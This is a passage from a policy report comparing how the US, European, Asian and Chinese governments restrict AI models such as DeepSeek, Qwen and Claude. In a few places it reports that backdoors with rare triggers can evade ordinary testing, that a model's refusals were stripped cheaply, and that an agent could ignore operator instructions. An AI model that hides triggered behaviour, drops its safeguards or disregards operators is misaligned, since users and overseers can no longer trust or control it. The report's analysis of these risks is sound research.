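Such a wide rule has some merit. An agency often cannot tell which model a product contains or whether the product contacts an outside server, and a ban on every derivative saves it from having to verify the seller's claims. The rule also costs little where a good substitute exists. By the calculation in the first section, if replacing a product costs $1 million and a hidden flaw would cost $50 million, an agency should replace the product once the chance of a flaw passes about 2%.

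Running the model offline changes the calculation because it removes some of the ways a flaw could do harm. Suppose isolation cuts the possible loss to $20 million, and the product is so deeply embedded that replacing it would cost $10 million. The threshold is then one in three. An order that treats both products alike assumes either that isolation makes little difference or that sorting the cases would cost more than it saved. DHS argues for neither assumption in its published reasons.

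Evidence about the models themselves would have made a better case. CAISI had found DeepSeek's agents far easier to hijack than American ones, a weakness that remains wherever the weights are run. CrowdStrike had found that R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned certain groups, and that a Llama model distilled from R1 often showed the same bias more strongly. The CrowdStrike result is open to doubt, as discussed earlier, but unlike the location of DeepSeek's servers, it bears directly on derivatives. Neither finding depends on assuming that DeepSeek meant harm.

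The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can grant an exception to an agency that shows a "compelling justification", such as the effect on an essential function, and proposes other ways to reduce the risk. An agency could propose isolation and testing, so the procedure leaves room to treat a local model differently. But requests were due within 60 days of the order's issuance. The notice does not specify how to count the days, but if they are counted from 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order.

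Enforcement will be uneven. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the order doesn't affect private computers and that products other companies build on DeepSeek will be hard to track.

### Laws, bills and contract terms

Congress had already covered some of the systems that DHS left out. Bot Mutiny reports that the annual defence law of December 2025 included a provision against using DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. DHS then extended the restriction to civilian agencies.

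According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, a Senate bill would cover the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service that comes from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, or a company High Flyer owns. An American company's retrained version of R1 comes from neither, so it would probably fall outside the bill, although the DHS order appears to cover it.

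The proposed No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, is broader. It would have the Federal Acquisition Security Council keep a public list of AI developed in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would bar agencies from buying or using anything on the list, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. A company could get its product removed by showing that it was free of a foreign adversary's control. Passing a security test would not get a product removed, because the list is based on who controls the developer rather than how the model behaves.

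Draft terms released for comment in March 2026 by the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, would have required contractors to use American AI systems. Such a rule needs no finding about any foreign country, and it would exclude Canadian and French models along with Chinese ones. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA adopted some of the public's comments and issued its policy on 1 October, in a form that contracting officers can use without waiting for formal rulemaking.

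Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### The House investigation

*Beijing's AI Playbook* is the most detailed public account of how American companies use Chinese models. Two House Republicans, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published it on 20 November 2026 after seven months of document requests, company briefings and closed meetings. Part of the report is classified.

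The three House case studies are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports what the companies said. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one that is part of a larger system might take six months.

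Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a base from Moonshot, and the public found out only when an independent developer recognised it. Airbnb and DoorDash used Chinese models without paying any Chinese developer or having a contract with one, so an investigator who looked for payments to Chinese companies would have missed that use. In the part of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the chairmen do not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

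The chairmen are open about why companies choose these models. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees had seen, behind six Chinese ones. In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen had already acknowledged that Chinese models can offer good performance, lower costs and more room for customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

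The lawmakers also concede that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Their argument therefore differs from most of DHS's and has to rest on how the models behave, what attackers can do with them, and how dependent American companies might become.

The fifth finding in the report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, is that Chinese models' security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is correct about testing, because a model could behave normally on 10,000 ordinary prompts and still contain a backdoor with a rare trigger.

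But the finding gives no reason to think that such differences exist. Suppose an official puts the chance of a hidden flaw at 10%, and an ordinary test would miss the flaw 99 times in 100. A clean result lowers the estimate only to about 9.9%, so the official should keep roughly the original figure, whatever its basis. Someone who treats the weakness of the tests as further evidence against the model is reasoning as Dulles did about Soviet offers to disarm, taking every result as confirmation of what they already suspected.

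The chairmen cite evidence of actual differences, including the research on insecure code and politically sensitive prompts. Researchers found those differences by testing, which is a better reason to add such tests than to give up on testing. The chairmen's 12 recommendations include a programme to evaluate Chinese models systematically.

Other evidence in the report concerns attackers. Someone could reduce the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. The chairmen also describe breaches at several South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American purchasing rule does little about these serious dangers, because criminals can download the weights without a federal contract.

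Dependence is a more direct concern for a buyer. The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's cheap network equipment, and note that some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. DoorDash estimates that replacing one system would take six months, which is a long time, but that it could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately, so it is not yet dependent on them.

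The chairmen recommend barring Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists a product's components. The last two would help enforce any of these rules, since a supplier can't remove a DeepSeek derivative it doesn't know it has. They would be useful even to an agency that wanted to test Chinese models before buying them.

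### Objections to the bans

According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, none of the three companies immediately answered a request for comment on the report. Airbnb and DoorDash had given investigators a partial defence, saying that neither had paid a Chinese developer, that Airbnb runs its models on American servers, and that DoorDash could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost at once. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley's outlet, The Record, that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money at the start.

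Open Source For You puts the price of some Chinese services at about $0.18 per million tokens, compared with roughly $4 for comparable American models. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks a ban on Chinese open models is impossible because the weights are freely available, and that it would raise free speech questions. Both objections apply more to a general ban than to a procurement rule, because the government can decline to buy a product without stopping anyone from publishing or downloading it.

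Some defenders of open models reject the premise that a model's origin shows how risky it is. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios that excellent open-source models "should be used", as quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run such models, including Chinese ones. Atlantic Council likens the calls for a ban to earlier alarms over strong encryption in the 1990s and over Linux, the free operating system that Microsoft's chief executive associated with communism in 2000. Linux is a useful precedent for free software that frightened its competitors, but a weaker one for language models, because experts cannot read a model's weights the way they can read Linux's source code.

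CEPA's *AI Confusion* describes Washington as divided between people who want to designate Chinese models a security risk and people who think this would mainly help expensive American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* proposes a middle position, in which both Chinese and American models could enter the American market only if they passed a safety assessment, and would be withdrawn if later tests revealed a flaw. China already screens models before their public release, so Beijing would find it awkward to object in principle.

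Even Booz Allen, the contractor whose tests found the largest gap in code quality, said it had no proof "at this point" that anyone had introduced the flaws intentionally. An agency can refuse a product that writes vulnerable code without such proof, but it needs comparable tests of the product it would buy instead.

### The designation of Anthropic

In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic, an American AI developer, a supply-chain risk after talks between the company and the Pentagon broke down in February. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the armed forces on terms that ruled out their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose.

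The government argued that elected leaders and commanders, not a supplier, should choose among lawful uses. It also argued that a company with such objections might disable or alter its model during an operation. Anthropic replied that it had no way to switch off or alter a model already running on the Pentagon's classified systems. It considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and accused the government of punishing it for stating its views in public.

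The designation has wider effects than a ban on use. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) observed in March that the Navy and the Pentagon had only barred their own people from using DeepSeek, while a designation pushes companies with government ties to drop the supplier. Anthropic argued that the law covered only work done under Pentagon contracts. The gap between the treatment of the two companies narrowed in July, when DHS issued its order.

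The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. One, an older defence procurement law, defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation under that law, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The other is the 2018 Act, which has a separate section that lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases without a recommendation from the council. That section refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person" rather than by an adversary.

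Challenges under the 2018 Act go to the D.C. Circuit, which has since backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* attributes the decision to a broad reading of the Act and suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. The ruling did not decide the California case before Lin, which concerned a different statute.

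Whichever side is right about the contract, the dispute was about who controls the model, not about a test that Claude had failed. Anthropic's two limits were safeguards by this report's definition, since they restricted what people could do with the model. The Pentagon saw them as a source of risk because they gave a supplier a say in military operations. That worry is reasonable, but a more cautious developer may give more cause for it than a careless one.

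The "supply-chain risk" label is therefore a poor measure of a model's safety. The government has applied it to a Swiss software company, a Chinese laboratory and an American one for largely unrelated reasons. A domestic model with weak refusals can avoid the label if its developer accepts every use the government wants.

The term also covers dangers that call for opposite choices. An agency that fears losing its model in the middle of an operation has a reason to prefer open weights on its own computers, because no developer can withdraw or change them. For that agency, a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 is a safer choice than an American model hosted by its developer. But if it also fears that R1 was manipulated during training, it has a reason to avoid the model wherever it runs.

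## Why do other governments treat the same models differently?

On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered American civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Two days later the French government began a trial that let its administrations use a DeepSeek model on a state-run platform. Both governments could download the same weights and read much of the same research, but they were guarding against different dangers and had different alternatives to DeepSeek.

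### The Czech warning and its exemption

The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, explained its position on DeepSeek at unusual length in its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), issued under the country's Cyber Security Act. The warning covers DeepSeek's apps, websites and programming interface (API) on devices that connect to critical infrastructure and other important information systems. In their risk assessments, operators of those systems must rate the threat "High", meaning likely to very likely.

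The agency exempts DeepSeek's open-source models if they run locally and cannot communicate with the company's servers. This fits its main concern about data reaching China. The agency also mentions political censorship, but explicitly separates it from the formal justification, so the exemption applies even if a local copy still gives politically slanted answers.

The exemption requires that a model's "entire source code" be "publicly available and analysable". DeepSeek publishes weights, which are not readable source code, and keeps its training data private. Read strictly, the condition might exclude every DeepSeek model from the exemption. NÚKIB presumably meant to exempt open-weight models in general, even though nobody can fully inspect them.

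NÚKIB cites Chinese law, past espionage and the app itself as reasons for its concern about data. Chinese law requires organisations to support intelligence work and keep it secret. A 2021 rule gives technology makers two days to report security flaws to the industry ministry, which passes them to the Ministry of State Security. Czech agencies link the Ministry of State Security to APT31, a hacking group that has attacked an unclassified network of the Czech foreign ministry since 2022. DeepSeek's phone app stores what users type on servers in China, and its iPhone version sends some device data unencrypted. The agency concludes that China is "highly likely" to use DeepSeek's products for intelligence.

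The evidence of access and motive is fairly strong. Other evidence adds little, such as the founder's attendance at a symposium hosted by China's premier, the company's offices in a state-subsidised technology district, and a former professor's patents on battlefield vehicles. Many successful Chinese AI companies could have similar connections, so these facts don't help distinguish a company that spies from one that doesn't.

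NÚKIB also notes that ten countries and territories had acted against DeepSeek by April 2025, and infers from their variety that they were responding to an objective risk. But the ten findings were not independent, since many of these governments share intelligence with one another, and NÚKIB itself drew on classified information from foreign partners. They also acted for different reasons. India is one of the ten, but its finance ministry had told staff to keep both ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office computers, which suggests a worry about hosted chatbots in general.

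The Czech government went further than the warning and banned DeepSeek's products in the state administration. Expats.cz's *Czech government bans China's DeepSeek AI, warns of security risks* (2025) reports that the government acted on the agency's recommendation. Radio Prague International's *Cyber Office warns against using products from Chinese company DeepSeek* says the ban covers the use of "any DeepSeek products", while The Record's *DeepSeek a threat to national security, warns Czech cyber agency* describes it as applying to employees' devices. Neither description makes clear whether a ministry may still run a local copy. Charles University in Prague applied the warning to its own staff but kept the exemption for open-source models.

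NÚKIB's broader *Warning* (2025), issued in September, treats the transfer of data to China as a threat in itself. It therefore covers any hosted service that sends data there, without a separate finding against each company.

### Bans on a named supplier

Australia acted five months before the Czechs. Its secretary of home affairs can issue directions that bind federal bodies under the Protective Security Policy Framework. On 4 February 2025 the secretary, Stephanie Foster, used this power to issue the Australian Government's *Direction 001-2025 on DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025). It required federal bodies to block DeepSeek's products and remove any they found.

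Foster's reasons for the ban were DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and the exposure of that data to orders made outside the courts, as quoted in InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. The direction binds "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", according to SpaceDaily's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI program on govt devices* (2025). HR Career adds that it does not cover private citizens or government-owned corporations such as Australia Post, and that bodies can seek an exemption for national security or regulatory work.

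According to Verdict, the Australian government said it banned DeepSeek because of security risk, not because the company is Chinese. The two reasons are hard to separate, since DeepSeek is exposed to Chinese orders only because it is a Chinese company. Yet the ban does not cover other companies with the same exposure. Western Australia imposed a matching ban and told its agencies that its position "does not extend to the use of other AI products" (WA Government, 2025). An agency there could therefore consider Alibaba's hosted Qwen service under the state's ordinary AI rules, though Alibaba is subject to the same Chinese laws.

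The direction may also cover more than its reasons justify. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* on applying it defines DeepSeek products as everything the company supplies "directly or indirectly". A copy of the weights downloaded from an American website and run in Melbourne arguably fits that definition, although no data would leave the building. Seventeen days after the DeepSeek direction, the Australian Government issued a similar one against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Antivirus software usually stays in contact with its maker for updates, so keeping data from Kaspersky means much the same as banning its products, whereas a government could keep data from DeepSeek and still run a downloaded copy of its model.

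Taiwan based its ban more openly on the model's origin. On 31 January 2025 its Ministry of Digital Affairs told public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek, describing it as a Chinese product that endangers national information security and citing transfers of data abroad. Taiwan has had rules since 2019 to keep products that threaten national cyber security out of government. On 3 February Premier Cho Jung-tai announced a ban across the public sector. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force, so Taiwanese officials need less evidence about a particular Chinese company before they judge the risk too high.

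### Privacy regulators

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against DeepSeek under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which protects members of the public as well as officials. On 30 January 2025 it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. In response to the Garante's earlier questions, DeepSeek had claimed that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

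In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on the recommendation of the country's Personal Information Protection Commission, while it worked to comply with Korean privacy law. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open. The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Downloads resumed in late April, so the regulator treated the problem as one the company could fix.

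In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. She argued that DeepSeek was sending German users' data to China without showing, as the GDPR requires, that the data would have protection equivalent to the EU's.

This rule puts the burden of proof on the company, so a regulator does not need to show that Chinese intelligence has read anyone's chats, or even wants to. The rule also applies to data sent to friendly countries. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, partly because of American surveillance. The Berlin decision therefore does not depend on assuming the worst about China in particular.

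The Berlin commissioner's objection to data transfers also does not apply to copies that send nothing to DeepSeek. Germany's public universities run such copies on their own servers. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) reports that Göttingen's university computing centre offers DeepSeek and six Qwen models through a service funded by the federal research ministry. The University of Potsdam has offered DeepSeek since February 2025.

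### Chinese weights on French state servers

The French Treasury dropped a Chinese model because of complaints about its answers, not concerns about data transfer. From early June 2026, about 100 of its 1,300 staff tested HéphAIstos, an internal chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen, which they could use even with confidential data. According to Clubic's *IA chinoise : Bercy stoppe un test après des réponses jugées biaisées* (2026), the Treasury stopped the test on 23 June after several users reported slanted answers about China. A model from the French developer Mistral replaced Qwen the next day.

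The Treasury could have found this problem before giving the chatbot to anyone, since testers had already published results for several Chinese models. Still, the episode counts in favor of a limited trial, because users noticed the fault within three weeks and the replacement took a day.

France's digital directorate, DINUM, continued to offer Chinese models through Albert API, its platform for administrations that build their own AI tools. The platform's *Modèles disponibles* lists DeepSeek V4 Flash as on trial from 26 July to 31 October 2026. DINUM warns there that this "extra-European" model may censor some answers, and advises administrations to use it only for writing code. One purpose of the trial is to find out whether the censorship rules out permanent use.

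Tristan Mendès France, a French writer, tested that advice in *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2* (2026). He asked DeepSeek 20 politically sensitive questions in French, 20 times each. It gave Beijing's line or refused in 86% of its answers, compared with 28% for Qwen3-Coder, the Alibaba model that DINUM planned to replace with DeepSeek. He also gave DeepSeek 17 coding tasks on the same subjects, 15 times each, and it refused or followed Beijing's line 58% of the time. DeepSeek never wrote the web page component he asked for to show the detention camps in Xinjiang that an Australian research institute had identified.

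These percentages are less precise than 400 or 255 answers would suggest, because a model tends to answer the same question the same way each time. DeepSeek answered "no" all 20 times when asked whether China invaded Tibet in 1950. The effective sample is closer to 20 questions and 17 tasks. Mendès France chose these because they were sensitive, so the results are little evidence of what a programmer writing tax software would encounter. They do show that restricting the model to code does not remove the slant. DINUM's notice also omits the uneven code security that CrowdStrike reported in DeepSeek-R1.

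French policy on American models helps to explain why DINUM hosts Chinese ones. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government barred civil servants from using services such as ChatGPT, to protect sensitive data, and required its staff to use a French model. Yet the state's own platform, Albert API, offers gpt-oss-120b, a model from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. The French state thus runs OpenAI's weights while keeping its data off OpenAI's servers, and it treats DeepSeek in much the same way.

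DeepSeek's V4 Flash may also be cheaper to run. It has 284 billion weights but uses only 13 billion of them for each token, while Mistral Medium 3.5, which Albert API offers only to partner ministries that request it, uses all of its 128 billion. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the weights used, so V4 Flash needs about a tenth as much as Mistral's model. However, it needs more memory, and DINUM does not give cost as its reason.

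### The EU agencies' tests

In October 2026, ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, confirmed that they were testing Chinese open-weight models. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, relays what three EU officials told Politico. The JRC is studying the models' capabilities, limitations and risks alongside those of leading American and European systems. It runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the Chinese developers for special access or licences. The Commission does not plan to use the models in its daily work.

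ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, said the agency is testing "a couple" of Chinese models. One Commission official said that safety and security were not the main focus of the JRC's tests, so a good result would not amount to security clearance. But if the JRC includes open-weight models from all three regions, it will have a better chance than CAISI had of separating the effect of a model's origin from the effect of open weights.

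Stanciuc reports no objection to the tests from any government or official. Critics have instead objected to how freely Europeans use the models. Mendès France calls Europe apathetic compared with the US Congress. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that uncritical adoption of Chinese open weights "simply substitutes one dependency for another".

It would replace a dependency on American suppliers that Europeans had several reasons to worry about in 2026. In its July action plan on AI and cyber security, the European Commission acknowledged that the most advanced cyber capabilities "are mainly developed outside" the Union. According to IAPP, Anthropic declined in the spring to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA about its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos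 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after talks that had run since the spring.

In June the US government went further and blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new Fable 5 model, according to *Anthropic retire Fable 5 suite à une décision américaine* (Rungta, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", as quoted in *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. The block applied to allies too, so an official in Brussels could not have avoided it by choosing a supplier from a friendly state.

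The JRC needed nobody's permission to download the Chinese weights, and no government can take them back, so they are a useful backup even for an official who distrusts them. The European Commission (2026) is also pursuing access that does require permission, through a planned "European blueprint" for getting advanced models to public and private organisations for cyber security. ENISA and the JRC are building a platform where operators in sectors such as energy and finance can try AI tools on mock networks.

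### State models with Chinese ancestry

Some governments have built their own models on Chinese ones. In November 2025, the national research programme AI Singapore released a version of Sea-Lion, its model for Southeast Asian languages, that was built on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions had used American base models. Singapore buys technology from both the United States and China and has no territorial dispute with China, so it has less reason than Taiwan to reject a model because it is Chinese.

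Portugal's state model, Amália, has a less visible connection. Its developers started from EuroLLM, a European model, but used DeepSeek to generate part of the safety training data and an Alibaba tool to filter it. Mendès France asked Amália 36 times, in three languages, about subjects such as the Xinjiang camps and the shootings of June 1989. It answered "no" 26 times, denying the events or abuses, whereas EuroLLM never did.

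A difference of 26 to 0 is too large to be chance, so something in the training after EuroLLM probably caused it. The DeepSeek data are an obvious possible cause, but the developers added other material too. They could test this explanation by retraining Amália without the DeepSeek data and repeating the questions. Asking about abuses by other states would also help show whether the model has learned to deny accusations in general.

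Amália contains no Chinese weights and sends nothing to China, so neither a ban on Chinese suppliers nor a ban on data transfers to China would cover it. The American order might, because it includes the phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations". NÚKIB foresaw part of the problem in 2025, when it warned that Chinese narratives could "trickle down" into products from other countries. It expected this to happen through DeepSeek's API, which would also have sent data to the company.

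### The maker's nationality or the place where data go

The table compares the decisions. "Allowed" means only that the decision itself does not prevent the use. A "derivative" is another organisation's product built on a Chinese model or its outputs.

| Decision | DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek's own hosted service | Local copy | Derivative product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech warning (critical systems) | Rated a high threat | Rated a high threat | Allowed if it cannot reach DeepSeek | High threat if it uses DeepSeek's API |
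| Czech ban (state administration) | Barred | Barred | Unclear | Unclear |
| Australia (federal bodies) | Barred | Barred | Unclear | Unclear |
| Taiwan (public sector) | Barred | Barred | Unclear | Unclear |
| Italy (privacy regulator) | Barred | Barred | Allowed | Allowed if no data reach DeepSeek |
| South Korea (privacy regulator) | New downloads suspended, February to April 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
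| Berlin (privacy regulator) | Reported as illegal | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed if no data reach DeepSeek |
| France (state platform) | Probably barred, as ChatGPT is | Probably barred | Allowed, with advice to use it only for code | Unclear |
| European Commission (JRC) | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed for tests, no daily use planned | Unclear |
| Portugal and Singapore (state models) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |

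The privacy regulators, and NÚKIB in its warning, judge the models mainly by where the data go, while Taiwan looks mainly at the maker's nationality. Australia justified its ban by concerns about data but applied it to a supplier, and the Czech government may have done the same. France applies different tests to different uses. It keeps data away from foreign hosts, requires a French model for its staff's general use, and accepts foreign weights for some work on its own platform.

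Nearly every government that has ruled on DeepSeek's app has objected to it, and they disagree mainly about local copies of the model. One would expect this if most of them were responding to evidence about data rather than assuming the worst about everything Chinese. But a rule about data doesn't protect a government from anything harmful already in the model's weights. For example, France's cyber security agency awards the SecNumCloud label to secure cloud providers. According to Mendès France, Cloud Temple holds this label and offers Chinese models. The label covers the hosting but not the models' answers.

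A rule based on nationality can also let through models that give false answers. Mendès France also questioned Mistral Medium, a French model, about the Xinjiang camps. In 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, it denied that the camps existed, but it never did so in French or English. A ministry that replaces Qwen with a Mistral model, as the French Treasury did, should still check the model's answers in every language its staff use.

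## How do China and Russia judge American models?

The leading American developers refuse to serve China or Russia. Officials there can download open-weight American models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and run them locally, but they can reach Claude or GPT only through middlemen. Each government also has its own rules against foreign AI.

### How registration keeps foreign services out of China

Under China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in effect since 15 August 2023, an American chatbot offered to the Chinese public has to go through the same assessment and filing as a Chinese one. The measures do not exclude a model because it is American. If a service from abroad does not comply with Chinese law, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) tells other bodies under Article 20 to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

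An American company could in theory file its model, but would have to train it to give acceptable answers about Chinese politics. Companies that sell other products in China have avoided the problem by using Chinese models. Alibaba's chairman said in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold there, and Tesla chose DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao for its cars in China.

The 2024 text of China's *Basic Security Requirements* required any provider building a public service on another company's foundation model to choose one already on file. A Chinese company therefore could not get around the filing rule by building its own public chatbot on Meta's open-weight Llama.

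The filing rule covers only services for the public, so a Chinese bank or laboratory can run Llama internally without filing it. Researchers linked to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science built ChatBIT, a question-answering model for military use, on Llama and described it in a June 2024 paper. The filing rule therefore controls what the Chinese public reads and is poor evidence of whether Chinese officials consider American weights dangerous.

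### The warning about relay services

Chinese programmers who want Claude or GPT often go through a relay, a service that passes their requests to the American developer under its own accounts. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that neither model officially supports users in mainland China and that more Chinese programmers were turning to relays.

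On 8 June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a warning about these services. In the text carried by Xinhua, the ministry says that some relays keep users' data and sell it to model developers for training, and that some pass off a cheap model as an expensive one. Others plant malicious code that steals passwords or gives an attacker control of the user's computer. Some also send data abroad without the security assessment that Chinese law requires, which could expose personal information, trade secrets or state secrets.

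Most of these dangers come from the relay and would be the same if the model were Chinese. The ministry implies this by describing relays as a gateway to models "at home and abroad", in Sinocism's translation. Only the transfer of data abroad depends on where the model runs. The ministry objects that the relay skipped a legal procedure for that transfer, but it does not accuse OpenAI or Anthropic of spying.

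The ministry advises people to choose authorised platforms with a direct official connection, to remove sensitive details before sending anything, and to change their access keys regularly. The first piece of advice effectively rules out Claude, because Anthropic authorises no platform in mainland China. American agencies also object to these relays. In their September advisory on distillation, they described proxies as a way for Chinese companies to extract the abilities of American models.

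### Hidden code in Claude Code

A month later China's industry ministry issued a more specific warning, about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The ministry's National Vulnerability Database (NVDB) said on 8 July that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 contained a "security backdoor". The NVDB said the code could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic's servers without their consent, according to *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026).

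*Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already acknowledged the week before that it put hidden code in Claude Code to track users' locations, in an attempt to stop distillation. The company responded to the warning by saying that people in China were never supposed to be using the tool. This does not answer the complaint that the tool collected data secretly, though it may justify cutting those users off. The affected versions span April to late June, and anyone who installed one, in China or elsewhere, could have had the hidden code on their computer.

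The word "backdoor" could mislead here, because the hidden code was in the program that runs on the user's computer. Neither the NVDB nor Anthropic described any hidden behaviour in Claude's weights. The case is closer to the flaws researchers found in DeepSeek's iPhone app than to the models in Sleeper Agents. Still, China has a confirmed example of an American AI company concealing a function in its product, while no one has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a released Chinese model. China lacks evidence that the data went to the American government or that the government asked for it.

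The NVDB also called the threat severe, but it advised users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to a newer one without the code, and to monitor their network traffic. An agency that distrusted every American tool would be unlikely to recommend a newer version of one. The American order against DeepSeek covers every version of the company's products, so users cannot comply by upgrading.

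Alibaba went further than the ministry. Constantin (2026) reports in *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* that the company ordered staff to stop using Anthropic's tools from 10 July. Anthropic had accused Alibaba in June of trying to copy its models, so Alibaba had its own reasons to keep Anthropic from seeing its engineers' work.

Chinese authorities have also warned about foreign software without mentioning its origin. A March 2026 notice, carried by the news site Huanqiu, covers the industrial use of OpenClaw, an open-source agent created by an Austrian programmer. The notice warns that the agent could ignore an operator's instructions and send wrong commands to machinery, stopping a production line or causing an accident. It also cites malicious plug-ins, control pages left open to the internet, and more than 80 known vulnerabilities. It advises companies not to give OpenClaw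 system-level permissions, which is sound advice for any agent.

### The H20 chip

On 31 July 2025 the CAC accused Nvidia of a more serious deception than Anthropic's. It summoned the company to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for China to stay within American export limits, and to hand over supporting documents. The US government had effectively banned the chip's sale that spring and then reversed the decision. Nvidia had announced two weeks before the summons that sales would resume.

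According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the CAC said it summoned Nvidia because American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry a tracking function and because American AI experts had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) adds that the White House had just promised, in its AI Action Plan, to explore location checks that would keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

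These reasons are evidence that some American officials wanted a tracking function and that engineers could probably build one, but they don't show that Nvidia had put one in the H20. Nvidia denied it the same day. In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company's chief security officer also argued against the American proposals, because attackers could exploit any built-in switch. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, he cited the Clipper Chip as a warning. That American encryption chip of 1993 gave the government built-in access, and researchers found fundamental flaws in it.

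The American proposals are weak evidence against the CAC's accusation. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. Lawmakers would have had less reason to demand this if they knew the chips already reported their location, although an intelligence agency could have hidden that function from them.

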